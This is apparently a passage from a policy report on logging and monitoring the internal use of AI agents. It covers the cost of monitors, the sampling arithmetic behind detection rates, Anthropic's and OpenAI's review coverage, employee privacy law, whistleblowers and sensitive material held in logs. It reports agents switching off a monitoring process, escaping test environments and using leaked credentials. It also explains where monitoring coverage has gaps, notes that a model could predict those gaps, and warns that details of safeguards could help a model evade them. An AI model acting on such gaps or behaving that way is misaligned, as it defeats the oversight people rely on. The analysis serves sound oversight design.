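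Ordinary compression can miss these repeats. The common program gzip finds repeated text only within the previous 32 kilobytes, and the last copy of a long conversation may start 800 kilobytes back. The gateway can remove repeats more reliably by splitting each request into messages, hashing each one and saving the text only when the hash is new. It also keeps an ordered list of hashes for each request, so an investigator can rebuild exactly what the model received.

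The list is necessary because many agent programs cut or summarise old messages when a conversation grows too long. Suppose a program dropped an instruction at step 60 and the agent violated it at step 70. An investigator with only the additions would think the agent had ignored the instruction, when it was no longer in the agent's prompt.

Storing each message only once makes deletion harder. Thousands of sessions may share system prompt 38, and the developer can delete its text only when the last of those sessions expires. If the stored copy becomes corrupted, all of their transcripts lose the prompt, so the developer needs reliable backups.

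### The price of reading everything

At an assumed $1 per million tokens, a monitor that reads all 10^12 tokens costs $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. Storing a year of the same text costs about $88,000 a year after compression.

*The Price of Tokenmaxxing*, from the investment firm Madrona, lists Anthropic's April 2026 prices per million input tokens as $1 for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, $3 for Sonnet 4.6 and $5 for Opus 4.6. Output tokens cost five times as much, but a monitor reads far more than it writes. At these prices, using Opus 4.6 to read a trillion tokens a day would cost $5 million a day. A developer would spend less because it pays its own computing costs instead of the list price, though chips that run a monitor can't do other work at the same time.

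Any conversion from tokens to dollars is rough, because published estimates of what companies spend on tokens differ widely. The Pragmatic Engineer estimates that Meta's 60.2 trillion tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's prices, or about $15 per million. SemiAnalysis estimates that Meta used 70 trillion tokens in February and that its usage would cost at least $50,000 per employee a year at list price. With the 85,000 employees that Fortune (2026) reports, that is about $5 per million, a third of the first figure. Both figures include the cost of output, so neither is a price for reading alone.

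A developer can cut the cost sharply by having the monitor read each session only once. Reading the 100-step session once takes 200,000 tokens, which cost 20 cents at $1 per million. Rereading the full history to judge each step takes 10.1 million tokens, which cost $10.10 before any discount for resent text. If all internal use consisted of sessions like this, reading each one once would cost about $20,000 a day instead of $1 million.

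A monitor meant to stop an action has to judge it before it happens, so only offline monitoring can wait until a session ends. Anthropic built a classifier of this kind for its evaluations after the incidents of July 2026. When a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Developers can limit the expense of monitors that block actions by using them only where an action could do serious damage, or by giving them only the last few steps to read.

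Reading only the model's outputs also saves money. For session 20931, at the Opus 4.6 input price, that costs about five cents, compared with $2.11 for reading everything. But a monitor that read only the outputs would see the agent switch off the monitoring process without seeing the rule against it in system prompt 38.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer can afford to read a very large number of agent transcripts. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of internal coding transcripts in five months. If there were 30 million transcripts averaging 200,000 tokens, reading each one once at $1 per million tokens would have cost $6 million, or about $40,000 a day. Running the agents cost far more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and researchers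 at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. If monitoring added a tenth to these amounts, it would cost more than $60 a day for the median researcher and more than $700 for one at the 90th percentile.

People can read only a tiny fraction of this text. According to the same OpenAI account, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. IT Brief UK describes a five-month period in which about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to staff for review, roughly 46 a week. Many of these conversations came from OpenAI's own red-teaming. Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts a week, which would take about 17 hours at 20 minutes each.

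The workload is this small because software discards most of the flags first. According to thezvi, the second stage of Anthropic's system reduces false positives by a factor of about 185. If nearly all of the 50 weekly transcripts are false positives, then without that stage staff would have to review more than 9,000 a week, enough to occupy about 77 full-time reviewers. The filter also discards true positives, and in two cases it discarded most of them.

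### What Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period up to 15 July, gives unusually detailed review rates. The table is based on the passages that thezvi quotes, and ai.rud.is lists the same percentages. The last two columns are calculations that assume the monitor recognises every harmful record it reads.

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | Chance of catching at least one of 100 harmful records | Harmful records needed for a 95% chance |
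|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from the most common agent programs | Outputs | All | 100% | 1 |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Outputs | 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompts and outputs | 25% | Over 99.9% | 11 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and outputs | 0.2% | 18% | About 1,500 |
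| An additional, inconsistent sample of all traffic | Prompts and outputs | 0.02% | 2% | About 15,000 |

Two models monitor the traffic. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the outputs, while Claude Opus 4.8 reads the prompts and outputs together and also reviews everything that Opus 4.6 flags. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the tokens from agent programs reach Opus 4.8 at some point, and the cybersecurity incidents all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

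"All" in the first row has exceptions. The monitors cover most internal users and skip some non-coding use. They also skip steps in which the model calls no tools, on the theory that these can't be dangerous. Thezvi objects that a model could plan or try to persuade a user in those steps.

These percentages describe how much Anthropic reviews, not how much it stores. It logs most of the non-coding traffic that the monitors skip, so it can still search that text later if something goes wrong. In a logging rule, "monitor 0.2% of sessions" would look similar to "keep 0.2% of sessions", but only the first would let an investigator go back to the other 99.8%.

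Anthropic gave no new rates when it extended its offline monitoring in August, so the figures in the table may no longer describe its practice. They still show how a developer might divide its budget for reading logs.

### What a sample can detect

The chance of detecting a problem at least once is

1 − (1 − p × s)^k,

where p is the share of records that the monitor reads, s is its sensitivity (the share of harmful records that it flags when it reads them), and k is the number of harmful records that the developer samples independently. With p = 0.2%, s = 1 and k = 100, each record has a 99.8% chance of escaping, and all 100 escape with a probability of 0.998^100, or 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of detection.

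Sampling is therefore good at finding common behaviour but poor at finding rare events. A 0.2% sample will almost certainly include some cases of cheating if an agent cheats on thousands of tasks, but it will miss a single step that sabotages an experiment 499 times out of 500.

If all 10^12 daily tokens were in the category sampled at 0.2%, Opus 4.6 could read the sample for $10,000 a day at list price. Raising the rate to 5% would cost $250,000 a day and increase the chance of catching at least one of 100 harmful records from 18% to 99.4%. Reading everything would cost another $4.75 million a day and add only 0.6 percentage points to that chance. If there were only one harmful record, though, going from 5% to full coverage would raise the chance of catching it from 5% to 100%. These figures assume a perfect monitor.

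The value of s must cover every step from the monitor to a person who acts, including the later filtering that GovAI warns about. If the monitor flags 80% of harmful records and the filter keeps 40% of those, s is 0.32. At a sampling rate of 25%, the chance of catching at least one of ten harmful records is then 57%, compared with 94% for a perfect system.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent, which is false when a monitor always misses a certain type of sabotage. A monitor that catches half of all attempts at random will almost certainly catch at least one of ten. But if it can detect one type of sabotage and never detects another, it will miss all ten attempts of the second type. Developers should report sensitivity separately for each type of planted attack, because an average can hide a type that the monitor always misses.

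A model or person who knows the rates can also choose where to act, so the relevant p is the rate for the chosen traffic, not the company's average. In the passage thezvi quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. Thezvi proposes giving every output, however harmless it looks, a small random chance of review. Reading a random 1% of everything would cost $10,000 a day at $1 per million tokens. An attacker would then face some risk of review in all traffic, but a single harmful act would still have a 99% chance of escaping review.

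### Sampling requests or whole sessions

A developer that samples 0.2% of requests gets different results from one that samples 0.2% of sessions. In the 100-step session, a harmful command at step 1 appears in the record of that request and in the history sent with each of the other 99. If the monitor reads prompts as well as outputs, request sampling has an 18% chance of picking up at least one copy. A harmful command at step 100 appears only once and has a 0.2% chance of being sampled, so an agent that does its damage at the end of a session is much harder to catch. A monitor that reads only outputs has a 0.2% chance of receiving the command, whichever step it occurs at.

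Sampling whole sessions removes this bias and wastes less money on repeated text. Reading 0.2% of requests means reading an average of 20,200 tokens per 100-step session. For the same cost, the monitor could read 10.1% of sessions whole, with each message stored and read once. Every step would have a 10.1% chance of review regardless of its position, and the monitor would also see the steps around it.

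When a developer samples whole sessions, k also changes to count harmful sessions rather than harmful steps. If one session contains 100 harmful steps, k is 1, and a 0.2% sample has a 0.2% chance of detecting the attack, compared with 18% if the developer sampled steps individually. Splitting an attack across many sessions raises k, but the monitor may then see only harmless-looking fragments. To catch such attacks, a developer can use metadata to group sessions by account or project and sample whole groups.

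### What zero findings support

Finding nothing in a random sample limits how common a problem can be. If a share r of records is harmful, the chance that n random records include none is (1 − r)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives r of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In the contractor case, this rule gave the limit of one in 1,000 for 3,000 clean exchanges. If the monitor catches only a share s of harmful records, the limit rises to 3/(n × s). If it catches 30% of them, the limit for the same 3,000 records is one in 300.

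The n in the rule must be the number of independent samples. A developer that reads 10,000 requests from 100 sessions might calculate a limit of 0.03%. But requests within a session are closely related, so the sample only supports the claim that no more than about 3% of sessions are harmful. The 50 transcripts that Anthropic's staff read each week can't support such a calculation, because the monitors selected them for looking suspicious.

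OpenAI's five months of monitoring produced no alerts at the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. Because the system read the transcripts instead of taking a small random sample, the main uncertainty is how many cases it read and failed to recognise. If it catches half of such cases, it would have a 6% chance of missing all of them if there were four. If it catches one in ten, it would have a 5% chance of missing all of them if there were 28. These chances depend on the monitor's sensitivity and the number of cases, not on the number of transcripts it read.

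## Employee privacy under each kind of logging

Employees write part of the text that a safety monitor reads, and some of it is not about work. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) mentions holiday planning, health questions, job applications and grievances about a manager. Prompts about work can be just as sensitive, because people use a model to write first drafts, try out guesses that turn out to be wrong, and ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague.

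A metadata record contains none of a session's text, but many records together reveal an employee's work habits. The entry for session 20931 shows only that employee 4471 used an agent for half an hour one afternoon. A year of such entries shows when she starts and stops work, how often she works at night, which projects she moves between and how her pace compares with other people's. If her sessions stop for three weeks and resume at half the old rate, a manager might guess that she has been ill.

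| Record | What it reveals about the employee | Who else it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Hours, pace, absences and projects | Colleagues who share her projects or approve her work |
| Content | Drafts, mistakes, complaints, and health or family matters | Anyone whose messages or files she pastes in or the agent opens |
| Action record | Changes and commands under her name, including some that an agent made | Owners and reviewers of the same files |
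| Derived record | A judgement such as "personal use", which may outlast the text behind it | People whom a summary names |

### What telephone records gave away

Telephone metadata can reveal intimate facts about people. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University used a smartphone app to collect records of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts from more than 800 volunteers. The records gave only numbers, times and lengths. According to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016), one volunteer had called a cardiologist, a drugstore and the hotline for a heart-rhythm monitor, and the researchers inferred that this person probably had cardiac arrhythmia. Another had called a gun dealer and a manufacturer's support line, and they inferred that this person probably owned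 a semiautomatic rifle.

These inferences came from a small selection of the volunteers, so they show that inferences like them are possible but not how often they work. Boing Boing (2016) quotes the researchers describing their dataset as small and unrepresentative.

The result applies only partly to a log of model use, because the other party in a gateway log is always a model, not someone like the cardiologist, whom a telephone number identifies. But if the log names the websites an agent visits, a clinic's web address reveals as much as its telephone number would. A developer needs those names for sealed test environments, but a count of outside connections would often be enough for an employee's ordinary browsing. The sizes and timings of streamed answers can also reveal a topic, so a log designed to protect privacy would omit them.

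The Stanford team also estimated that an investigator following calls for two steps from one telephone could reach about 25,000 people. Company logs can similarly link employees through shared projects. If every employee shares projects with 30 others, a two-step search from one employee can reach up to 30 + 30 × 30 = 930 colleagues.

### What European law requires

Europe's leading case on reading employees' messages is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company in Bucharest had asked a sales engineer to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customers' enquiries, and its rules banned personal use of office equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week, then summoned him and showed him charts indicating that he used the internet more than his colleagues. He said he had used Messenger only for work. Within an hour of the summons, the company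 confronted him with 45 pages of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some intimate. It dismissed him the following month.

The charts were metadata and the 45 pages were content. A Romanian court held that reading the messages was the only way to check his answer. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life. According to the Council of Europe, one reason was that they had not established whether his employer had warned him that it might monitor his messages.

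The judgment lists what national courts should consider in such cases: advance notice, the extent of the monitoring, the employer's reasons, less intrusive alternatives, the consequences for the employee, and safeguards. It requires stronger justification for monitoring the content of communications than for monitoring their flow. A content log kept only to enforce the rule that only cleared staff may query model X would probably fail this test, because metadata is enough to enforce that rule. Content logging is easier to defend when it enforces a rule about what agents do, because metadata can miss a disabled monitor, as it did in session 20931.

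Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's very similar version, an employer also needs a lawful basis to store prompts, because storing a prompt counts as processing personal data even if nobody ever reads it. *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises against relying on consent because workers can rarely refuse their employer freely.

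An employer may instead rely on a legal obligation, but it has to come from UK law under the UK rules, or from EU or member-state law under the GDPR, so a duty under California's SB 53 doesn't count. A developer that logs its London or Dublin staff to satisfy SB 53 will usually have to rely on its "legitimate interests". It must identify a genuine purpose, show that the logging is necessary for that purpose, and weigh the purpose against the employees' interests. Employees can then object on grounds specific to their situation, and the developer has to stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for legal claims. A British or EU law that specified the log's fields would give developers a firmer legal basis.

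The necessity test affects what the log can contain. In one ICO example, an employer uses webcam images to check when remote staff start work, which probably breaks the law because login times would show the same thing. In another, a bank that monitors all email needs an additional legal condition because it may capture messages to a union representative or occupational health staff. Prompts can contain the same kinds of information, so a developer that logs them should expect to need that condition too. It should also assess the risks before logging starts, consult staff or their representatives, tell staff what it records, and limit who can read the logs.

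Retention is harder to justify. Under the guidance, employers must not keep monitoring data "just in case" it proves useful, and an archive for investigating unknown future incidents comes close to that. The incidents of 2026 give developers a better argument, because Anthropic took seven to eleven months to notice some of them. Those delays support keeping agent transcripts for about a year, but not keeping every employee's conversations for five years.

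Staff can request copies of their own data, so a developer must be able to find one person's records. But an index by employee also makes it easier for a manager to look someone up. The developer can let the privacy team search by name while giving safety reviewers only session numbers.

British rules may become stricter. Illingworth reports that a government consultation on workplace monitoring closed on 30 September 2026. Its options were a statutory code of practice, a duty to consult unions before introducing monitoring, and non-binding guidance.

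### A works council's veto in Germany

Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the agreement of its works council, a body elected by the staff, before introducing technical systems for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The Federal Labour Court applies the rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A metadata log that records who started each session therefore needs agreement, just as a content log does.

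The council's right does not apply where a statute already settles the matter. In a 2008 case about an American company's code of conduct, the court held that foreign law does not displace the right, so a developer with a works council in Munich could not use SB 53 to bypass the council.

In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, partly because the employer had no access to the data. A developer that runs its own gateway does have that access. Its agreement with the works council would probably have to settle who may open a transcript and whether managers may use the log in appraisals. The developer could apply the same terms to its other offices.

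### California and US federal law

The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees' data since 1 January 2023. A developer large enough to be covered must tell staff what kinds of personal information it collects, why, and how long it will keep each kind or how it decides that. It may collect and keep only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose. Employees can ask to see, correct or delete their data, though the developer can refuse to delete data it needs for security or to meet a legal obligation. The Act also covers inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone, so a developer that deletes a transcript still has duties over the labels derived from it.

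California requires notice, a stated retention period and a defensible purpose for a content log, but not employees' consent. The Act gives extra protection to the contents of emails and texts unless the business is their intended recipient. A developer can argue that it is the intended recipient of prompts typed into its own model, but that argument is much weaker for a private email that an agent opens during a task.

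Federal law requires less. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting messages and breaking into stored ones, but it allows interception with one party's consent and lets a service provider access what it stores. A developer that runs the model, stores the sessions and gives staff clear notice is unlikely to violate the Act. The National Labor Relations Act does more to limit what a monitor can look for. It protects most private-sector employees when they act together over pay and conditions, with or without a union, and an employer that spies on such activity may break the law. Flagging complaints about management would therefore carry a legal risk that flagging sabotaged experiments does not.

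British law applies to processing by a developer's London office even when the model runs in Texas, so the developer can't avoid the stricter rules by keeping its log in America. Giving an American affiliate access to the transcripts can also count as a restricted transfer abroad, which needs its own safeguards.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that limits how much people read without limiting what the company records. A model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews sessions of internal coding agents. It receives everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning and tool calls, and sends more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

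The arrangement protects employees well against casual reading. By IT Brief UK's figures, people read about one transcript in 30,000 if the total was 30 million. An engineer who ran 20 sessions a day for 240 days a year could expect someone to read one of their transcripts about every six years.

That estimate holds only while OpenAI keeps the monitor's purpose narrow. The monitor looks for misbehaving agents, but an administrator could instruct a similar system to search the same stored text for staff who criticise the company. Employees' privacy therefore depends on rules about who may change the monitor's instructions and who may search transcripts that the monitor hasn't flagged.

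When an agent is flagged, a reviewer has to read the employee's request to judge what the agent did, and may end up judging the employee's wording too. OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to work around restrictions when a request inadvertently encouraged them to. The reviewer may also see anything personal in the same session. Removing unrelated messages before review would help, although the software doing this could also remove the instruction that explains what happened.

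If OpenAI measures coverage by sessions, the unmonitored 0.1% is still 30,000 sessions out of 30 million. Staff have the most privacy in these sessions, but custom set-ups are a poor choice for an exemption from monitoring because agents in them may have unusual tools or permissions.

### Staff who report wrongdoing

A log can identify the author of an anonymous report even if nothing in the report does. A content log may show that an employee asked the company's model what SB 53 protects or had it tidy up a draft. Metadata alone may be enough if only three people opened the relevant evaluation results that week.

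Companies already have tools for this kind of search. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a February 2026 account from The Information, which cited one person familiar with the matter. OpenAI's security team reportedly gives news articles about internal matters to a version of ChatGPT that can search company documents, Slack messages and emails. The tool then suggests which files or channels held the information and who had access to them. Whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way is unclear. The same method would work equally well for finding someone who had written to the attorney general as for finding someone who had leaked to a journalist.

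SB 53 protects some of these people. Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, reproduced by FindLaw, bars a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

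Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the reporting employee monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any accused in them. The section doesn't expressly forbid a developer to search its logs to identify the reporting employee. An employee could argue that such a search means the channel isn't anonymous, but a logging rule should ban these searches outright.

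LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the law's protections. "Covered" employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read that definition. Other employees can still report violations of law under California's general whistleblower statute. Neither law generally protects contractors, whom developers often use for red-teaming and safety evaluations. The labour commissioner can impose a fine of at most $10,000 for retaliation, although an employee can also sue for damages.

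LawAI also points out that anyone who reports in good faith can use the internal channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Logs are most dangerous for employees who use the channel properly but make an honest mistake on thin evidence, because they could have no claim under the new section if the company found out who they were.

Logs can also prove a whistleblower right. If an employee reports that an agent switched off a monitor and that managers did nothing, the transcript shows what the agent did, and the record of who opened the transcript, and when, can show that managers knew. Without these records, it may be the employee's word against the company's. If the developer must preserve the relevant records once it receives a report, the employee also doesn't have to secretly take copies.

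In a retaliation lawsuit, the employee first has to show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. An access log showing that a manager searched for the employee's sessions two days after the report would help the employee. But with a complete archive of the employee's prompts, the developer could also search years of material for another reason for dismissal.

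A narrow complaint can lead to a wide review of employees' messages. Illingworth describes how BT, after one report of misuse at its Dundee contact centre, reviewed three months of Teams messages and dismissed two people. Both won unfair dismissal claims, with awards of £26,396 and £31,553, but it took them a year. A rule that safety logs can be used in disciplinary cases only for the incident that justified opening them would prevent much of this.

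### Should staff expect full monitoring?

The law partly supports the view that anyone who works with models this powerful should expect the company to record everything, because the monitoring workers can reasonably expect depends on their job. In the ICO's example, a miner would expect to wear a tracking device underground, but an office worker would not. A researcher with access to an unreleased model that can break into computers has more reason to expect scrutiny than most office workers.

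A recent criminal case supports this view. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of using a hidden device to record conversations in an executive conference room. He is presumed innocent. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that the complaint cites chatbot prompts about building a recorder and queries in a productivity tool about meeting rooms and calendars. Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had used its models to work out where the device came from and who had planted it.

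The case supports keeping records more strongly than it supports reading all of them. OpenAI's investigation began after staff found the device plugged into the back of a television. A targeted search with a stated reason could have used the same records without anyone routinely reading colleagues' prompts.

Monitoring also isn't lawful just because employees expect it. The ICO states explicitly in its guidance that an employer cannot justify excessive monitoring by writing it into a policy. A researcher who has been notified of logging has reason not to ask the company's model about a medical test, but if she does ask, her question is still irrelevant to safety.

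There is little evidence for the usual objection to full monitoring, that staff will move their work to tools nobody logs. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a warning from NordLayer that companies have dozens of unsanctioned chatbots in use. But NordLayer sells a product for finding them, and the warning doesn't show that monitoring drove staff to use them. Illingworth never puts anything personal into his institution's Copilot, an example of how people may hold back when they assume a record exists. At OpenAI, only a tiny share of coding traffic was outside the monitor, but a company can't count work that moved to tools it doesn't know about.

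If logging leads employees to move some of their AI use elsewhere, the kind of use they move matters more than the amount. An employee who asks a health question on her own phone doesn't undermine the log's purpose, though one who puts company code into an outside chatbot creates a security problem. Neither is using the developer's internal models, and neither can reach an unreleased checkpoint from a private account. The serious loss of coverage would come from staff who load the weights in a local set-up that bypasses the gateway. Access controls on the weights can prevent this without anyone reading prompts. Staff would also have one less reason to bypass the gateway if the developer offered them a released model without tools for private questions and logged only the metadata.

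### When agents start most of the sessions

Privacy becomes a weaker objection to content logs as agents do more of the work. In session 20931, the employee typed one prompt at the start. If it was 60 tokens long and the agent program resent it in all 14 model requests, it made up 840 of the 412,000 input tokens, or 0.2%. A sub-agent's transcript may contain nothing that a person typed for it. Messages between two agents aren't an employee's private correspondence, so an employer should find it much easier to give the weightier reasons that the European Court of Human Rights requires for reading content.

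A developer could store employees' own messages separately and require a stronger reason to open them. The separation would be imperfect because agents repeat and paraphrase their instructions. Investigators also sometimes need the original request, as in the case of the deleted jobs, where they had to judge whether an agent had gone beyond it. But routine reviews of commands and tool results usually wouldn't need the request.

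Agents that can read email, calendars or shared documents may also record private details about people who never used them. An agent that searches a team's messages for the cause of a fault may copy a colleague's note about a hospital appointment into its transcript, and the colleague may not know that the transcript exists. Limiting which mailboxes an agent can open protects colleagues better than trying to remove such details afterwards.

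Metadata logs may become more intrusive as content logs become less so. When one employee directs hundreds of agents, the number of sessions and tokens under her name looks like a measure of her productivity. OpenAI's chief executive has already quoted the monthly token count of the company's heaviest user. The ICO warns against this kind of reuse. In its example, an employer that collects office network data to plan desk space should not use it to measure performance without a new legal justification. Replacing employee numbers with codes would make such comparisons harder. But the records would still be personal data under European law while the company held the key linking codes to employees, and it needs that key to trace a breach.

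## Sensitive research inside the logs

A content log of internal use also gathers much of a developer's most valuable and most dangerous research in one archive. An agent's transcript includes whatever the agent reads. If only 12 engineers are allowed to open a repository and one of them asks an agent to fix a bug in it, the transcript will contain the files the agent reads, and anyone who can open the transcript can read them too. The log's access rules therefore have to be at least as strict as those for the most restricted system that agents use.

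| Material | How it enters a content log | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased code and training methods | Coding agents read and write it | Copy a method without paying for the failed experiments behind it |
| Unpublished software vulnerabilities | A model finds a flaw and writes a working attack | Break into systems until users install a fix |
| Biological and chemical test material | Red-teamers question models that have no safety filters | Read answers that the released model would refuse to give |
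| Safety test designs | Evaluation jobs send the tests to the model in full | Train a model to pass the tests without making it safer |
| Credentials | Agents open configuration files and print command results | Log in as the developer or as another company |
| Partners' data | Agents work in vendors' test environments or on files that partners share | Harm a company that may not know the log exists |

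An incident from 2026 illustrates the credentials problem. Anthropic reports that 15 systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package, and that one of them leaked credentials the model then used to open a security vendor's database. Anyone with an unedited transcript of that run could have tried the same credentials until their owner changed them.

These materials stay dangerous for different lengths of time. A stolen password is useless once its owner changes it, and a software flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once users install the fix. A training method may be worth stealing for a year or two. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous stay dangerous indefinitely, so long retention is hardest to justify for biological material.

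### What metadata still gives away

A metadata log contains none of this text, but it can reveal a secret project. Anyone who reads the record of session 20931 learns that internal checkpoint 0217 exists. A scheduler entry can reveal much more. A job that runs for 60 days on 20,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, performs between 2.6 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 operations at 25% to 35% utilisation. A competitor with that one entry could estimate the size of the developer's next model months before its release. A sudden rise in red-team sessions on one checkpoint in later entries would suggest that a release is close.

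Charnock and colleagues say disclosure could harm a developer, for example by revealing a new training run early. They suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay, and publishing normalised compute figures instead of raw ones. A developer could set January's internal compute at 100 and report 140 for June. The public would learn how fast internal use was growing but not how large it was. An inspector couldn't compare this index with hardware hours and would still need the raw entries.

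### Theft, leaks and training data

Outsiders can steal a log, sometimes without breaking in. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Those entries came from a public service, but the same mistake with an internal log would expose everything in the table above.

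Insiders can steal research using access they already have. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had pasted text from internal files into a notes program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A content log would give someone like him another, more convenient place to copy from, because transcripts often explain what the code is for. A second log that records who opens which transcripts can expose bulk copying.

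Hackers could also steal logs that a developer has given to a regulator. California and New York collect summaries rather than logs, so the nearest precedent comes from finance. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and took companies' unpublished results. The Commission later said that traders had made more than $4 million from them. A stolen archive of attack code could do damage for much longer than stolen earnings figures, which lose their value on the day they are published.

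A developer may also train a later model on its own logs, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a related accident, in which published transcripts from an earlier safety experiment entered the model's training data, after which early versions of the model sometimes behaved as if they were in the experiment's fictional scenario. With internal logs, the main danger is that a model learns to recognise the tests recorded in them. One precaution is a canary, a unique string that the developer puts in every sensitive transcript so that a filter can remove those transcripts from training data. The canary fails if someone paraphrases a transcript or copies part of it without the string.

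Models also read logs. Anthropic uses Claude to monitor and search its transcripts, so a model may read records of its own earlier sessions. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could use details of safeguards to evade them. A developer can reduce this risk by barring ordinary agents from the log store and giving the models that read it no other tools.

### The ChatGPT log orders

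*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to train their models, and other news organisations joined it. The disputed logs recorded customers' use of OpenAI's models, not the company's internal use. But American courts can order a company to produce any relevant records it holds, so the case is the best available guide to what might happen to internal logs.

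In the first order, Wang's *Order* (2025), the magistrate judge directed OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that the company normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT, its Team version and most use through the API. It did not cover the Enterprise or Education versions, or customers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their data.

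*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general preservation duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved, except for most conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A developer that promises staff or partners to delete transcripts after 90 days should therefore add that a court can extend the period. Customers whose text OpenAI had never stored were not exposed to this risk.

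The parties next disputed how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually agreed to 20 million, which they picked from a list of metadata that OpenAI had supplied. In its December 2025 objection, OpenAI (2025) proposed that, instead of producing the whole sample, it search for keywords and for short runs of words that matched the publishers' articles, and produce only the conversations this found. By the publishers' own estimate, 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant in this way, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. For the rest, OpenAI offered what it called non-content metadata, such as classifier labels showing what people used ChatGPT for.

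The courts rejected the proposal. According to the National Law Review, the magistrate judge considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting the parties' use of the logs enough to protect privacy. She also held that conversations unrelated to the articles could matter, because OpenAI's defence relied on ChatGPT's many other uses. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her orders in January 2026.

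OpenAI's labels would have had the usual weakness of derived records, since the publishers could not have checked them without reading the conversations.

In March 2026 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe these conversations as recently discovered. When a developer forgets an archive, its inventory is incomplete and it is exposed to legal risk.

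O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, report that the publishers asked for sanctions in July, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI now relies on the logs in its defence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats. Neither side could have tested that figure without the content of the chats.

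In one ruling in the case, the magistrate judge refused OpenAI's request for logs of the *Times*'s own use of a tool built on OpenAI's models. The newspaper had argued that the logs were covered by reporters' privilege, which protects journalists' sources and unpublished work. An AI developer could not claim that privilege for its engineers' prompts. It could claim lawyer–client privilege for some of them and ask for a protective order over trade secrets, but a protective order limits who sees the material and doesn't excuse the developer from handing it over.

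### Safeguards and what they cost in evidence

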